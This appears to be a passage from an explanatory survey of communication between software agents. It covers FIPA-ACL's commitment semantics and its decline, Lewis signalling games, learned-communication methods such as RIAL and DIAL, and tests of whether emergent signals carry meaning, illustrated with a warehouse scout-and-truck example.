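Suppose the wrapping station records the pallet at 15:50, the gate records its arrival at 17:25, and the log contains no cancellation or release. An outsider can conclude that carrier B broke its commitment without seeing its code. If the wrapping station had recorded 16:10 instead, carrier B would have owed nothing. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) contrasts this approach with the mental-state reading, in which the sender of a promise commits itself only to *intending* the task. An observer would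 need to know the agent's inner workings to check that.

The outsider needs more than the messages, because wrapping and arrival are physical events. The two companies have to agree in advance whose scanner records count. They also have to agree on a penalty for cancelling, because a promise that carrier B can cancel without one is worth little. The check shows only whether carrier B delivered, not whether it was sincere at 15:30.

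Two agents can also disagree about a commitment because, as Chopra and colleagues point out, messages may cross in transit and each agent computes the commitments from the messages it has seen so far. For example, a customer may conclude that a merchant is committed to deliver while the merchant concludes that it is not. Chopra and Singh redefined the operations on commitments to prevent such mismatches.

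The nine researchers who wrote the 2011 statement agreed that meaning in open systems should rest on social concepts, that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for such systems, and that commitments are important. Several of them had developed commitment-based approaches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They disagreed about how much commitments can explain. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis argued that commitment alone is not enough to define what messages mean. Frank Dignum warned that flexible, meaning-based protocols need more computation, and advised designers to check whether their application needs the flexibility. Singh thought researchers should stop trying to write one general-purpose language and let each community define its own messages.

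### What became of FIPA-ACL

FIPA did not change its official semantics, and its standards work moved to the IEEE, a larger professional association for engineers. According to FIPA, the IEEE accepted it as its eleventh standards committee on 8 June 2005. Seven years later, the committee still lacked people to turn FIPA's specifications into IEEE standards, and Huget (2012) sent a mailing list an appeal titled *FIPA wants you!* for new members to write and review the standards. The University of Bologna's *History* page records that the committee approved a new FIPA standard in January 2012, but that standard was a template for documenting how developers build software.

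FIPA-ACL was used mainly in research, including the Agentcities test network. Petrova and colleagues found that the share of computer science publications mentioning FIPA-ACL or agent communication languages peaked in 2003, at about 44 per 100,000. This measures academic attention, not use in industry. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) calls FIPA a failed attempt at standardisation.

Authors disagree about why it failed, and some of their explanations have more behind them than others.

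The need for shared ontologies has the best support. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that FIPA's `ontology` field was only a label, with no mechanism for reconciling two agents' vocabularies. Agentcities is practical evidence, because complying with the standard was not enough there. The Semantic Web, a separate project to add machine-readable meaning to web pages, also depended on shared ontologies. Petrova and colleagues report that it stalled too, largely because nobody had a business reason to pay for the annotation.

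Indirect evidence points to competition from web services. Developers built gateways to connect FIPA agents to web services, including one for JADE, which suggests that the mismatch was a practical problem. In the same publication count, the share for "semantic web service" peaked in 2008 at more than three times FIPA-ACL's highest share. This fits a shift of interest towards the web but does not show that the web caused FIPA's decline.

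The evidence that heavy formal semantics limited FIPA-ACL's adoption is mixed. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* blames the overhead of formal languages such as FIPA-SL, and in 1999 Wooldridge predicted that software engineers were unlikely to accept a language if nobody could verify that agents conformed to it. But JADE let developers ignore the formal semantics, so many of them avoided that overhead. Web protocols also spread without offering any way to verify what a sender believes.

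The claim about platform dependence is the weakest. *Coral Protocol* (2025), a white paper for a newer agent protocol, says that FIPA's directories and management services proved cumbersome outside research test beds. That is plausible, but the paper promotes a competing design. It also says that FIPA dissolved by the mid-2000s, but that is when FIPA joined the IEEE.

Petrova and colleagues mostly blame the agents themselves. In their view, the agents of the time could not reason or adapt well enough to produce applications that justified adopting a complicated standard. If that is right, a simpler FIPA-ACL would probably have struggled too.

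## Training agents to develop their own signals

The scout and the truck are playing a Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis, who described it in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both earn a reward if the act fits the state. Here the states are the two docks, each open half the time. The signals are 0 and 1, and the acts are driving left and driving right.

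A pure strategy is a fixed rule with no randomness. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, lists four for the sender and four for the receiver, which gives 16 pairs. Each cell below shows how often the truck reaches the open dock:

| Scout's rule | Truck: 0 → left, 1 → right | Truck: 0 → right, 1 → left | Truck: always left | Truck: always right |
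|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left → 0, right → 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Left → 1, right → 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs always succeed, two always fail, and twelve succeed half the time. In the four pairs at the bottom right, called pooling equilibria, the scout sends the same signal whatever it sees, and the truck drives to the same dock whatever it receives. Neither agent can do better by changing alone, because the truck would still ignore a scout that reported the open dock, and a truck that responded to the signal would still get the same signal whichever dock was open.

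### How a lucky round becomes a convention

*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) uses a learning rule simple enough to work by hand. The scout has one urn for each dock, and each urn starts with one ball marked 0 and one marked 1. The truck has one urn for each signal, with one ball marked left and one marked right. The scout draws from the urn for the open dock and sends the number on the ball. The truck draws from the urn for that signal and drives in the direction marked on the ball. Both put their balls back, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn.

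Suppose the left dock is open in round 1, the scout draws 0, and the truck draws left. The scout's left-dock urn now holds two 0s and one 1, and the truck's urn for signal 0 holds two lefts and one right. The next time the left dock is open, they succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.61. When the right dock is open, their chances fall slightly, to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 0.42, because the scout may still send 0, and the truck is now more likely to go left in response. The average has risen from 0.5 to 0.514.

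| Round | Open dock | Signal | Truck drives | Result | Average chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | Left | Success | 0.514 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | Left | Failure | 0.514 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | Right | Success | 0.556 |
| 4 | Left | 0 | Left | Success | 0.587 |

Each success makes the agents more likely to repeat the same choices, and so to succeed again. If the scout had drawn a 1 in round 1 and the truck had still driven left, the opposite code would have gained the early advantage.

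Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, credit Argiento and colleagues with a 2009 proof that this two-state game ends in a perfect code. Barrett simulated 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, and three still had a success rate below 0.8 at the end, though they eventually reached a perfect code too. The docks also need to be open about equally often. Skyrms notes that if one state is much more probable, the receiver may always choose the act that suits that state and ignore the signal, and then the sender has no reason to report anything.

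### Stuck at two thirds

With three docks and three signals, the pair can end up with this code:

| Open dock | Scout sends | Truck drives to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 2 | A |
| B | 1 | B or C |
| C | 1 | B or C |

The truck always finds dock A, but it has to guess between B and C. If it picks B with probability q, the overall success rate is 1/3 + q/3 + (1 − q)/3 = 2/3, whatever q is.

An observer can see that one signal is wasted, since dock A has two and dock C has none of its own. But if the scout starts sending signal 2 for dock C, the truck still drives to A. If the truck starts going to C on signal 2, it fails whenever the scout uses that signal for A. In Barrett's simulations, 9.6% of runs with three states got stuck this way. With more states, more runs failed to reach a success rate of 0.8, from 21.9% with four states to 59.4% with eight.

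Barrett also found that spare signals helped. With three states, a fourth signal cut the failure rate from 12% to 1.5% over 200 runs, and with a fifth he saw no failures. Engineers can often add spare signals. Removing a ball after each failure raised the share of successful four-state runs from 78.1% to 99.2%, but the same penalty made eight-state runs worse. Those did best with a reward of two balls and a penalty of one.

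The learning rule is therefore partly to blame. Shearer's *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* proposes a different rule, which breaks each choice into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. The paper proves that this rule reaches an optimal code for any number of states, even when some states are more likely than others.

### When signals arise

For agents to develop their own signals, one has to know something that another needs. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) notes that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and none sees everything.

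The channel also has to be limited for the pair to develop a compact code. With a fast enough link, the scout could send the whole camera picture and leave the truck to work out what matters. If the scout can send only one bit, the pair has to learn to use it to signal which dock is open.

Finally, the agents' interests have to overlap. Suppose the owner of the left dock pays the scout for every truck that arrives there, whether the dock is open or not. The scout will learn to send whatever makes the truck drive left. The signal no longer depends on which dock is open, so the truck does best to ignore it, and communication stops. A learned code would suit the buyer and the carriers poorly for much the same reason, since Carrier B would learn to send whatever won it the job at the highest price.

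Communication is more feasible when interests conflict only partly. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a child wants food whether or not it is in need, and a parent wants to feed it only if it is. If signalling need carried no penalty, the child would always do it, and the signal would be useless. But if the penalty is greater than the value of the food to a child without need, and less than its value to a needy one, only the needy child gains by signalling. *Maynard Smith revisited* has learning agents play this game, choosing between silence, a weak signal with a penalty of 0.25 and a strong one with a penalty of 0.75, to show that they reach the equilibria of the theory.

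### RIAL

Urns work for two docks but not for camera images, because every possible image would need its own urn. A neural network can respond similarly to similar images, and Foerster and colleagues developed two methods that use such networks.

In the first, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is just another action. The agents use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total future reward, Q, of each action available to it. After each step it moves the estimate for the action it took towards this target:

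```
target = reward + γ × (highest Q among the next actions)
```

The factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the scout sees that the left dock is open and values both signals at 0.5. It sends 0, the truck arrives, and both agents receive a reward of 1. The scout's estimate for sending 0 goes up, so it will prefer 0 the next time the left dock is open. In the experiments, agents chose the action with the highest estimate 95% of the time and a random one otherwise.

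The network estimates the values of physical actions and messages separately, so an agent with five moves and four messages needs nine outputs instead of 20. Q-learning programs normally store old experiences and train on them again, but Foerster and colleagues had to turn this off because a record of how the truck used to react to a signal is misleading once the truck's behavior has changed.

RIAL's weakness is that the scout learns little from a failure, because a reward of 0 doesn't show whether the scout sent the wrong signal or the truck misread the right one.

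### DIAL

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), gives the scout better feedback. Developers train a neural network with gradients, which show how its error would change if a number inside it were slightly larger or smaller. During DIAL training, the scout's output feeds directly into the truck's network, as if the two were one large network. The gradient of the truck's error can then pass back through the message into the scout's network. This gives the scout a direction and a size for its correction, whereas RIAL gives it only a reward.

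A gradient can't pass through a hard choice between 0 and 1, because a tiny change in the scout's output almost never changes the bit. DIAL therefore treats the scout's raw output m differently in training and in use:

```
training:  message = 1 / (1 + e^-(m + n)),   n drawn from N(0, σ²)
in use:    message = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0
```

Here n is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which Foerster and colleagues usually set to 2. The training formula maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

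The noise prepares the scout for the hard threshold. If m is 0.5, noise of up to one standard deviation either way can put the message anywhere from 0.18 to 0.92, so the truck can learn little from it. If m is 6, the same noise leaves the message between 0.98 and 1. The scout's network therefore learns to produce numbers far from zero, which give messages so close to 0 or 1 that the threshold barely changes them. When Foerster and colleagues trained without noise on one of their tasks, the outputs stayed near the middle of the range.

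The developer needs both networks in one program during training, typically in a simulator. Afterwards the agents run separately and exchange only bits.

### The switch riddle and the image games

Foerster and colleagues compared both methods against a baseline of agents that could not communicate. Their first task was based on a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch, which the prisoner can leave on or off. The prisoner can also announce that everyone has visited the room. The group earns 1 if this is true and −1 if it is false. The switch is a one-bit channel that only the next visitor can read.

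The experiments used three or four prisoners instead of the riddle's hundred. Even with four, each prisoner has 4 to the power of 88,572 possible policies, by the paper's formula. With three prisoners, every version of RIAL and DIAL learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL with *shared parameters*, meaning that all the agents ran copies of one network, learned fastest and also did best with four prisoners. RIAL without shared parameters did no better with four prisoners than agents with no communication channel.

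The code for three prisoners was easy to read. After the second day, the visitor could tell from the switch position whether one or two prisoners had already been in the room.

The other two tasks used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the colour-digit game, each of two agents sees a red or green digit, sends one bit and then chooses between two actions. The reward depends on the colours and on whether the digits are odd or even. One bit can't carry both facts, and whether a digit is odd or even affects the reward more. In the multi-step game, each agent sends one bit per step and has to guess the other's digit after five steps. The last bit arrives too late to inform the guess, so only four are useful.

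DIAL clearly outperformed RIAL in both games. In the multi-step game, DIAL's agents developed a binary code for the ten digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In the colour-digit game, RIAL stayed near poor solutions. The paper explains the difference with a simpler game in which every message has the same average reward before any code exists, so RIAL's sender has no basis for choosing one message over another. DIAL's gradients also depend on what the receiver saw and did, so they do not cancel out.

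These results support passing gradients through the channel, but only when one developer trains a few cooperating agents. A company is unlikely to let an outsider's training program send gradients into its network.

### Continuous vectors and discrete symbols

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, avoided the problem of hard choices by never making any. In their model, CommNet, agents send one another vectors, which are lists of ordinary decimal numbers. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (2023) goes through the steps. Each agent's network turns its observation into an internal vector h and shares it with the others. The agent combines the vectors that arrive into one input c, uses h and c to compute a new h, and may repeat the exchange several times before choosing an action. The original CommNet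 takes a plain average, which for agent i among N agents is:

```
c_i = (1 / (N − 1)) × (sum of h_j over all other agents j)
```

With four trucks in the yard, each would receive the average of the other three vectors. The input stays the same size however many trucks join, but a truck can't tell from an average which of the others is blocking the gate. Vectors also use far more bandwidth than single bits, and a person reading the logs sees only columns of decimals.

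Other researchers kept discrete symbols. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used a *referential game*. A sender and a receiver see the same two images, but only the sender knows which one is the target. The sender sends a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and the receiver has to pick the target. Two simple networks learned to do this.

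Developers can train such a pair by policy gradient. The sender's network gives each symbol a probability, and the sender draws one at random. If the reward R turns out higher than a baseline b, such as the recent average, training makes that symbol more likely for that image. If R is lower, training makes the symbol less likely:

```
change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(symbol | image)
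```

The sender again learns from one number per exchange, so it needs many exchanges to separate good symbols from lucky ones. The *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation lets the receiver's gradient reach the sender instead. If symbol i has probability p_i, the sender adds a random number g_i, drawn from what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, to log p_i. Picking the symbol with the highest total is the same as drawing at random from the original probabilities. The relaxation replaces this pick with a soft mixture:

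```
y_i = exp((log p_i + g_i) / τ) / sum over j of exp((log p_j + g_j) / τ)
```

The temperature τ controls how soft the mixture is. If two symbols have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and random numbers 0.2 and 0.5, the receiver gets a blend of 0.63 and 0.37 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 it gets 0.996 and 0.004, which is almost a clean choice. In the *straight-through* version, the receiver gets the clean choice and training uses the gradient of the blend. Havrylov and Titov used this version in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) to train agents that send sequences of symbols.

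*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of making messages discrete, with five runs per method on each of four tests. The simplest method sends a hard bit but is trained as if the threshold weren't there. It did best when agents had to compare numbers over a perfect channel, scoring 4.97 out of 5. But in a similar test in which half the messages had one bit flipped, it scored 5.14 out of 10, while the four methods that add noise in training all scored above 9.8. Agents trained with noise had mostly chosen three-bit messages that stayed distinguishable after an error. Noise in training therefore looks close to essential for a scout on a noisy factory radio. For general use, the paper recommends DIAL's noisy unit, a straight-through version of it, or straight-through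 Gumbel-softmax.

### Why training from scratch often fails

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues studied agents that train independently, as in RIAL. Two such agents often stay in a pooling equilibrium and never start using the channel.

A slight regularity in the scout's signals can be too weak for the truck to learn from. Suppose the left dock is open 60% of the time, and the scout sends 0 with probability 0.55 when the left dock is open and 0.45 when the right one is. After a 1, the left dock is still open with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.22), or about 0.55. The truck should drive left after either signal, so the scout isn't rewarded for signalling more consistently. Developers often make this worse by rewarding random behaviour so that agents explore, which pushes the scout's signals back towards noise.

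Sharing parameters helps because one network learns both to send and to receive. Centralised training, as in DIAL, helps because gradients from the receiver's errors directly adjust the sender. Eccles and colleagues object that passing gradients between agents effectively turns them into a single entity. They instead give agents individual training bonuses based on *positive signalling*, where a sender's messages depend on what it observes or intends, and *positive listening*, where a receiver's behaviour changes with the message. Both terms come from *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019).

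The signalling bonus builds on mutual information, which measures how much the message m depends on the sender's experience x:

```
I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)
```

H(m) is how unpredictable the message is overall, and H(m | x) is how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows what the sender has seen. A scout with a reliable code scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. One that always sends 0 scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that chooses its message by coin toss scores 1 − 1 = 0. Maximising H(m) − H(m | x) directly gave poor results, so Eccles and colleagues aimed for a moderate value of H(m | x) instead of zero.

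For the listening bonus, the receiver's network estimates how likely it would be to take each action if it had received no messages. The bonus grows with the difference between those probabilities and the actual ones. It doesn't depend on whether the reaction is right, so a truck that responds to messages by always driving to the closed dock earns it too. Both bonuses are meant only to get the agents using the channel. The agents then have to work out the code from the ordinary reward.

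Eccles and colleagues tested them on two tasks, with 50 runs per setting. In the first, the speaker sees one handwritten digit, the listener sees another, and the listener has to name the sum. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure in a set of tunnels but only the other can reach it. The table shows the share of runs that did better than agents could manage without communication:

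| Bonus | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Paying the speaker for its influence on the listener, an idea from earlier work, brought no significant gain in either task.

Agents that start to communicate don't always do it well. In many Treasure Hunt runs, the finder reported on only one tunnel and left its partner to search the rest, much like the code that never separates docks B and C. Both tasks were also fully cooperative, and Eccles and colleagues warn that when agents' interests diverge, the bonuses could make an agent easier to exploit through the channel.

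All of this assumes that the channel works everywhere. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. The sender first has to find a working phone booth, and it gets a bonus for reaching places where its actions change what the receiver observes. After it finds one, the agents learn a code using DIAL.

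### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work focuses more on poor connections and limited computing power. *SANEmerg* (2026) ranks the parts of each message by how much they contribute and sends the most useful ones first when bandwidth is short. It also penalises complexity to suit agents with little computing power. The paper reports up to 28% better performance than existing methods, with 46% less bandwidth and 52% less computation. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, train messages to reduce uncertainty about what will happen next, and report large gains over earlier methods in tests that included narrow and lossy channels. Both sets of results come from the methods' own developers. Training still determines what the messages mean, as it did in 2016.

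*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) reviewed 29 publications and found no method that was best for every problem. For large groups of agents, Wittner stresses methods that need little computation. Questions remain open even for the smallest signaling games, which have two states, two signals and two acts. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) sorts these games into seven families by their equilibria, and the simple learning rules it tests converge fully in only some of these families.

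Some researchers now doubt that agents should invent the whole code. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) argues that learned protocols need a lot of training, break easily and are hard to debug. It proposes agents that predict what will happen and share their plans. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes grounding messages in natural language, with extra training objectives alongside the reward. Other researchers start from pretrained language models, which already share a language. Either change would be excessive for a scout with one bit to send. Natural language makes more sense when a person has to read the messages, or when the truck has to work with scouts it never trained with.

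## Testing what a learned signal means and whether it is used

Suppose training is over and an engineer has a log of 1,000 trips. Each entry lists the open dock, the scout's signal and the dock the truck drove to. Counting 0 as left and 1 as right, the signal matched the open dock on 900 trips, so the scout reports the dock fairly reliably. But the truck ignores the signal. It drove left every time and reached the open dock on only 500 trips.

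With two docks, the engineer can detect the problem from the success rate. In a busier yard, success also depends on how well the truck drives, so the engineer needs separate tests for the scout, the truck and the code.

### Blocking the channel

The easiest test is to block the channel and see whether anything changes. Here nothing does, because the truck drives left and succeeds half the time with or without a signal. If the truck followed the signal, it would succeed on 90% of trips with the channel open and about 50% with it blocked.

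A drop in success doesn't prove that the signals carried information, though. Ryan Lowe and colleagues, in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn that neural networks may fail on inputs unlike those in their training data. A truck that has always received a 0 or a 1 may drive badly when it receives a blank, even if the signals were noise.

The engineer can avoid this by feeding the truck the signal from a different trip. The truck still gets a normal mix of 0s and 1s, but they are now unrelated to the docks. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses a similar test, called a yoked control, to study whether agents develop messages about themselves. In the control, an agent gets back a message it sent in another episode.

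Lowe and colleagues recommend a slower test, which is to train one pair of agents with the channel and another from scratch without it. If the pair with the channel earns more reward, it is using the channel in some way. If both pairs earn the same, the pair with the channel may still be communicating, because the other pair may have settled on a fixed convention that works equally well.

### Measuring positive signalling

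The engineer can measure the scout's side with mutual information, H(m) − H(m | x). The scout sends 0 and 1 equally often, so H(m) is 1 bit. For someone who knows which dock is open, the signal is still wrong one time in ten:

```
H(m | x) = −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits
I(m; x)  = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits
```

A scout that is right 90% of the time therefore delivers only about half as much information as a perfect scout, because the truck can't tell which signals are wrong. The calculation doesn't include the truck's behaviour, so the scout scores 0.53 bits whether the truck obeys the signal or ignores it.

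Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and found that most covered only the sender's side. One of these is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, and they built a case in which it is misleading.

Two agents play a game in which a table sets each agent's reward for every combination of their actions. Both agents see both tables, which change at random every round, and they exchange messages before acting. After training, one agent's messages clearly indicated what it was about to do. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced every message with a random one before the partner received it. The table shows speaker consistency for games with two, four and eight actions per agent:

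| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Partner receives random messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The correlation between an agent's messages and its actions was just as strong when the messages could not have helped either agent. Lowe and colleagues attribute this to the network computing messages and actions from the same internal layer. During training, that layer came to separate situations by the best action, so the messages also differed by action. The partner had little use for the messages anyway, because it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the reward tables alone.

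They don't claim that this happens often. But developers commonly let messages and actions share layers, so a high signalling score from such a network is weak evidence of communication.

### Measuring positive listening

To find out whether the truck uses the signal, the engineer has to change the signal and keep everything else the same. Comparing signals with the truck's movements in the log can wrongly suggest that the truck uses the signal, or that it doesn't.

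Suppose a truck never reads the signal but has its own camera, which also picks out the open dock 90% of the time. If the signal and the camera err independently, the signal and the truck's choice agree on 82% of trips (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Their mutual information in the log is then 0.32 bits, even though the signal has no effect on the choice.

If trucks arrive equally often from the north and from the south, the same dock is on the left for some and on the right for others. A truck that follows the signal then turns left after half of the 0s and right after the other half, so its turns look unrelated to the signal across the whole log. Lowe and colleagues point out this flaw in *instantaneous coordination*, a measure that compares one agent's messages with the other's actions.

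Their alternative is the *causal influence of communication* (CIC). The tester takes one situation o, forces each possible message m in turn, and records the probability of each action a that the receiver might take:

```
P(a | o)     = sum over m of P(m) × P(a | o, m)
influence(o) = sum over m and a of
               P(m) × P(a | o, m) × log [ P(a | o, m) / P(a | o) ]
CIC          = average of influence(o) over many situations
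```

With both signals weighted equally, a truck that always obeys scores 1 bit, and one that always drives left scores 0. In the published algorithm, P(m) is instead the sender's own probability of sending m in that situation. A scout that never makes a mistake would send only one of the two signals in any situation, so the other would get no weight and the score would be 0 however well the truck obeys. Equal weights are therefore safer for a pair like ours.

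In the random-table games, Lowe and colleagues found almost no influence. On their scale, a score of no effect is the natural logarithm of the number of messages available, not 0. The three sizes of game had 4, 6 and 10 messages, so their no-effect values were 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. The average scores were 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the score was within 2% of the no-effect value.

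*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, treats high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for communication. That claim is too strong for the one-step version, which covers only the receiver's next action and would miss a truck that stored the signal and used it three turns later. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a sample of messages and following their effects for longer.

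A positive score also means little by itself. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak demand and adds a version that requires sensitivity. Under the original definition, even a truck that slows very slightly after receiving a 1 counts as listening.

### Success on images of nothing

Agents can pass all these tests with a code that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the referential game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which a sender helps a receiver pick one of two images. They used photographs of 463 concepts, such as beavers, and gave the sender 100 symbols. In one version, both agents saw the same two photographs. In the other, they saw different photographs of the same two concepts, which should have led them to use symbols for concepts.

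Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise, which contain no objects at all. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time:

| Trained on | Success on its own game | Success on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 83% | 87% |

The symbols can't have stood for beavers if they worked as well on noise. When researchers swapped which of two noise images was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The agents were apparently comparing low-level properties of the two images. These figures come from the best of 100 training runs for each game, and in the different-photograph game only 19 runs succeeded.

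An equivalent check for the scout would be to show it two empty docks under different lighting. If its signal follows the brighter side, it has learned to report light, and the code will fail when the sun moves.

### Compositional codes

A code is *compositional* if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Suppose the scout can send two symbols and must also report whether the ramp is dry or wet:

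| State | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Left dock, dry | 00 | 00 |
| Left dock, wet | 01 | 01 |
| Right dock, dry | 10 | 11 |
| Right dock, wet | 11 | 10 |

Code A is compositional, because the first symbol always gives the dock and the second always gives the ramp's condition. In code B, a second symbol of 1 means the ramp is wet at the left dock but dry at the right. The truck can do equally well with either code, since both give every state its own message.

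*Topographic similarity* measures whether similar meanings get similar messages. For every pair of states, the tester counts how many attributes differ and how many symbols have to change to turn one message into the other:

| Pair of states | Attributes that differ | Changes in A | Changes in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left dry, left wet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right dry, right wet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left dry, right dry | 1 | 1 | 2 |
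| Left wet, right wet | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left dry, right wet | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Left wet, right dry | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The score is the rank correlation between the attribute column and the column for the code. It is 1 for code A and −0.5 for code B.

*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) proposed two stricter measures. *Positional disentanglement* is high if each position in the message is informative about only one attribute. Code A scores 1, and code B scores 0.5 because its first symbol still gives the dock. *Bag-of-symbols disentanglement* ignores position and considers only how often each symbol occurs. Code A scores 0 on this measure because a message with one 0 and one 1 could mean "left, wet" or "right, dry". Code B scores 0.33, so an engineer who used only this measure would wrongly prefer code B.

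Researchers have since added more measures. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) notes that topographic similarity does not account for free word order, and adds separate scores for word order, synonyms and symbols with several meanings. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) measures whether agents string together separate parts for different attributes or fuse several attributes into one part.

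### When structure appears, and whether it helps

A compositional code is desirable partly because agents could use it for combinations they have never met. For example, a pair of agents that had learned code A without ever seeing a wet right dock could still work out that its signal is 11.

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested this with 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes by asking two one-symbol questions. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and scored perfectly on those in every setting.

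When Kottur and colleagues gave each agent 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. The agents named both attributes correctly for only 25.6% of the objects they had not seen. Cutting the vocabularies to three questions and 12 answers improved this result somewhat, but the code was still not compositional. Kottur and colleagues then allowed only four answers and erased the answering agent's memory between questions. Each question then asked for one attribute, the answers kept their meanings, and success on new objects rose to 74.4%. This last step changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

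In 2020, Chaabouni and colleagues found evidence that the small world was part of the problem. They varied the number of attributes and values and held back 10% of the combinations from training. Agents generalised almost perfectly if the set of possible inputs was large enough. The codes that generalised came from worlds with at least 625 combinations, about ten times as many as Kottur and colleagues used.

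These codes often had little structure. The link between compositionality and success on new combinations was statistically significant in only four of 141 settings. In the setting examined most closely, codes with over 98% success on new combinations had topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

When Chaabouni and colleagues froze a sender and trained a new receiver from scratch, the receiver did learn more compositional codes faster, with correlations between compositionality and learning speed of up to 0.87. But Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote codes by hand and showed that a non-compositional one can be as quick to learn as a compositional one, or quicker, depending on the task. They suggest that researchers should aim directly for fast learning and generalisation. For the warehouse, this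 means testing the scout with new trucks and new combinations instead of relying on a structure score.

Message length is also a poor guide to content. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues had agents name 1,000 inputs, some far more common than others. Human languages tend to have short words for common things, but these agents used their longest messages for the most common inputs. Longer messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and nothing penalized the speaker for length. When a penalty was added, the pattern began to resemble human language. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) offers a way to detect padding by measuring a message's *useful length*, which is the shortest opening part from which the receiver can reconstruct the input almost as well as it ever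 will.

### Harder tests and larger groups

In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues used large collections of photographs and found that differences between codes don't show up in easy tests. They trained pairs of agents to pick the target from 64, 256 or 1,024 images. When tested with 16 images, every pair scored above 99.7%. With 1,024, they scored 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1% respectively. Topographic similarity did not track success on new photographs. The researchers propose training new listeners on a different task and measuring how quickly and how well those listeners learn it.

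Researchers also expected larger groups of agents to develop better codes, as human communities do, but found little or no consistent benefit. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita and colleagues (2022) suspect that this is because the agents are usually all alike, and that group size starts to matter once they differ. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues got better results by having speakers copy the most successful speaker in a sample.

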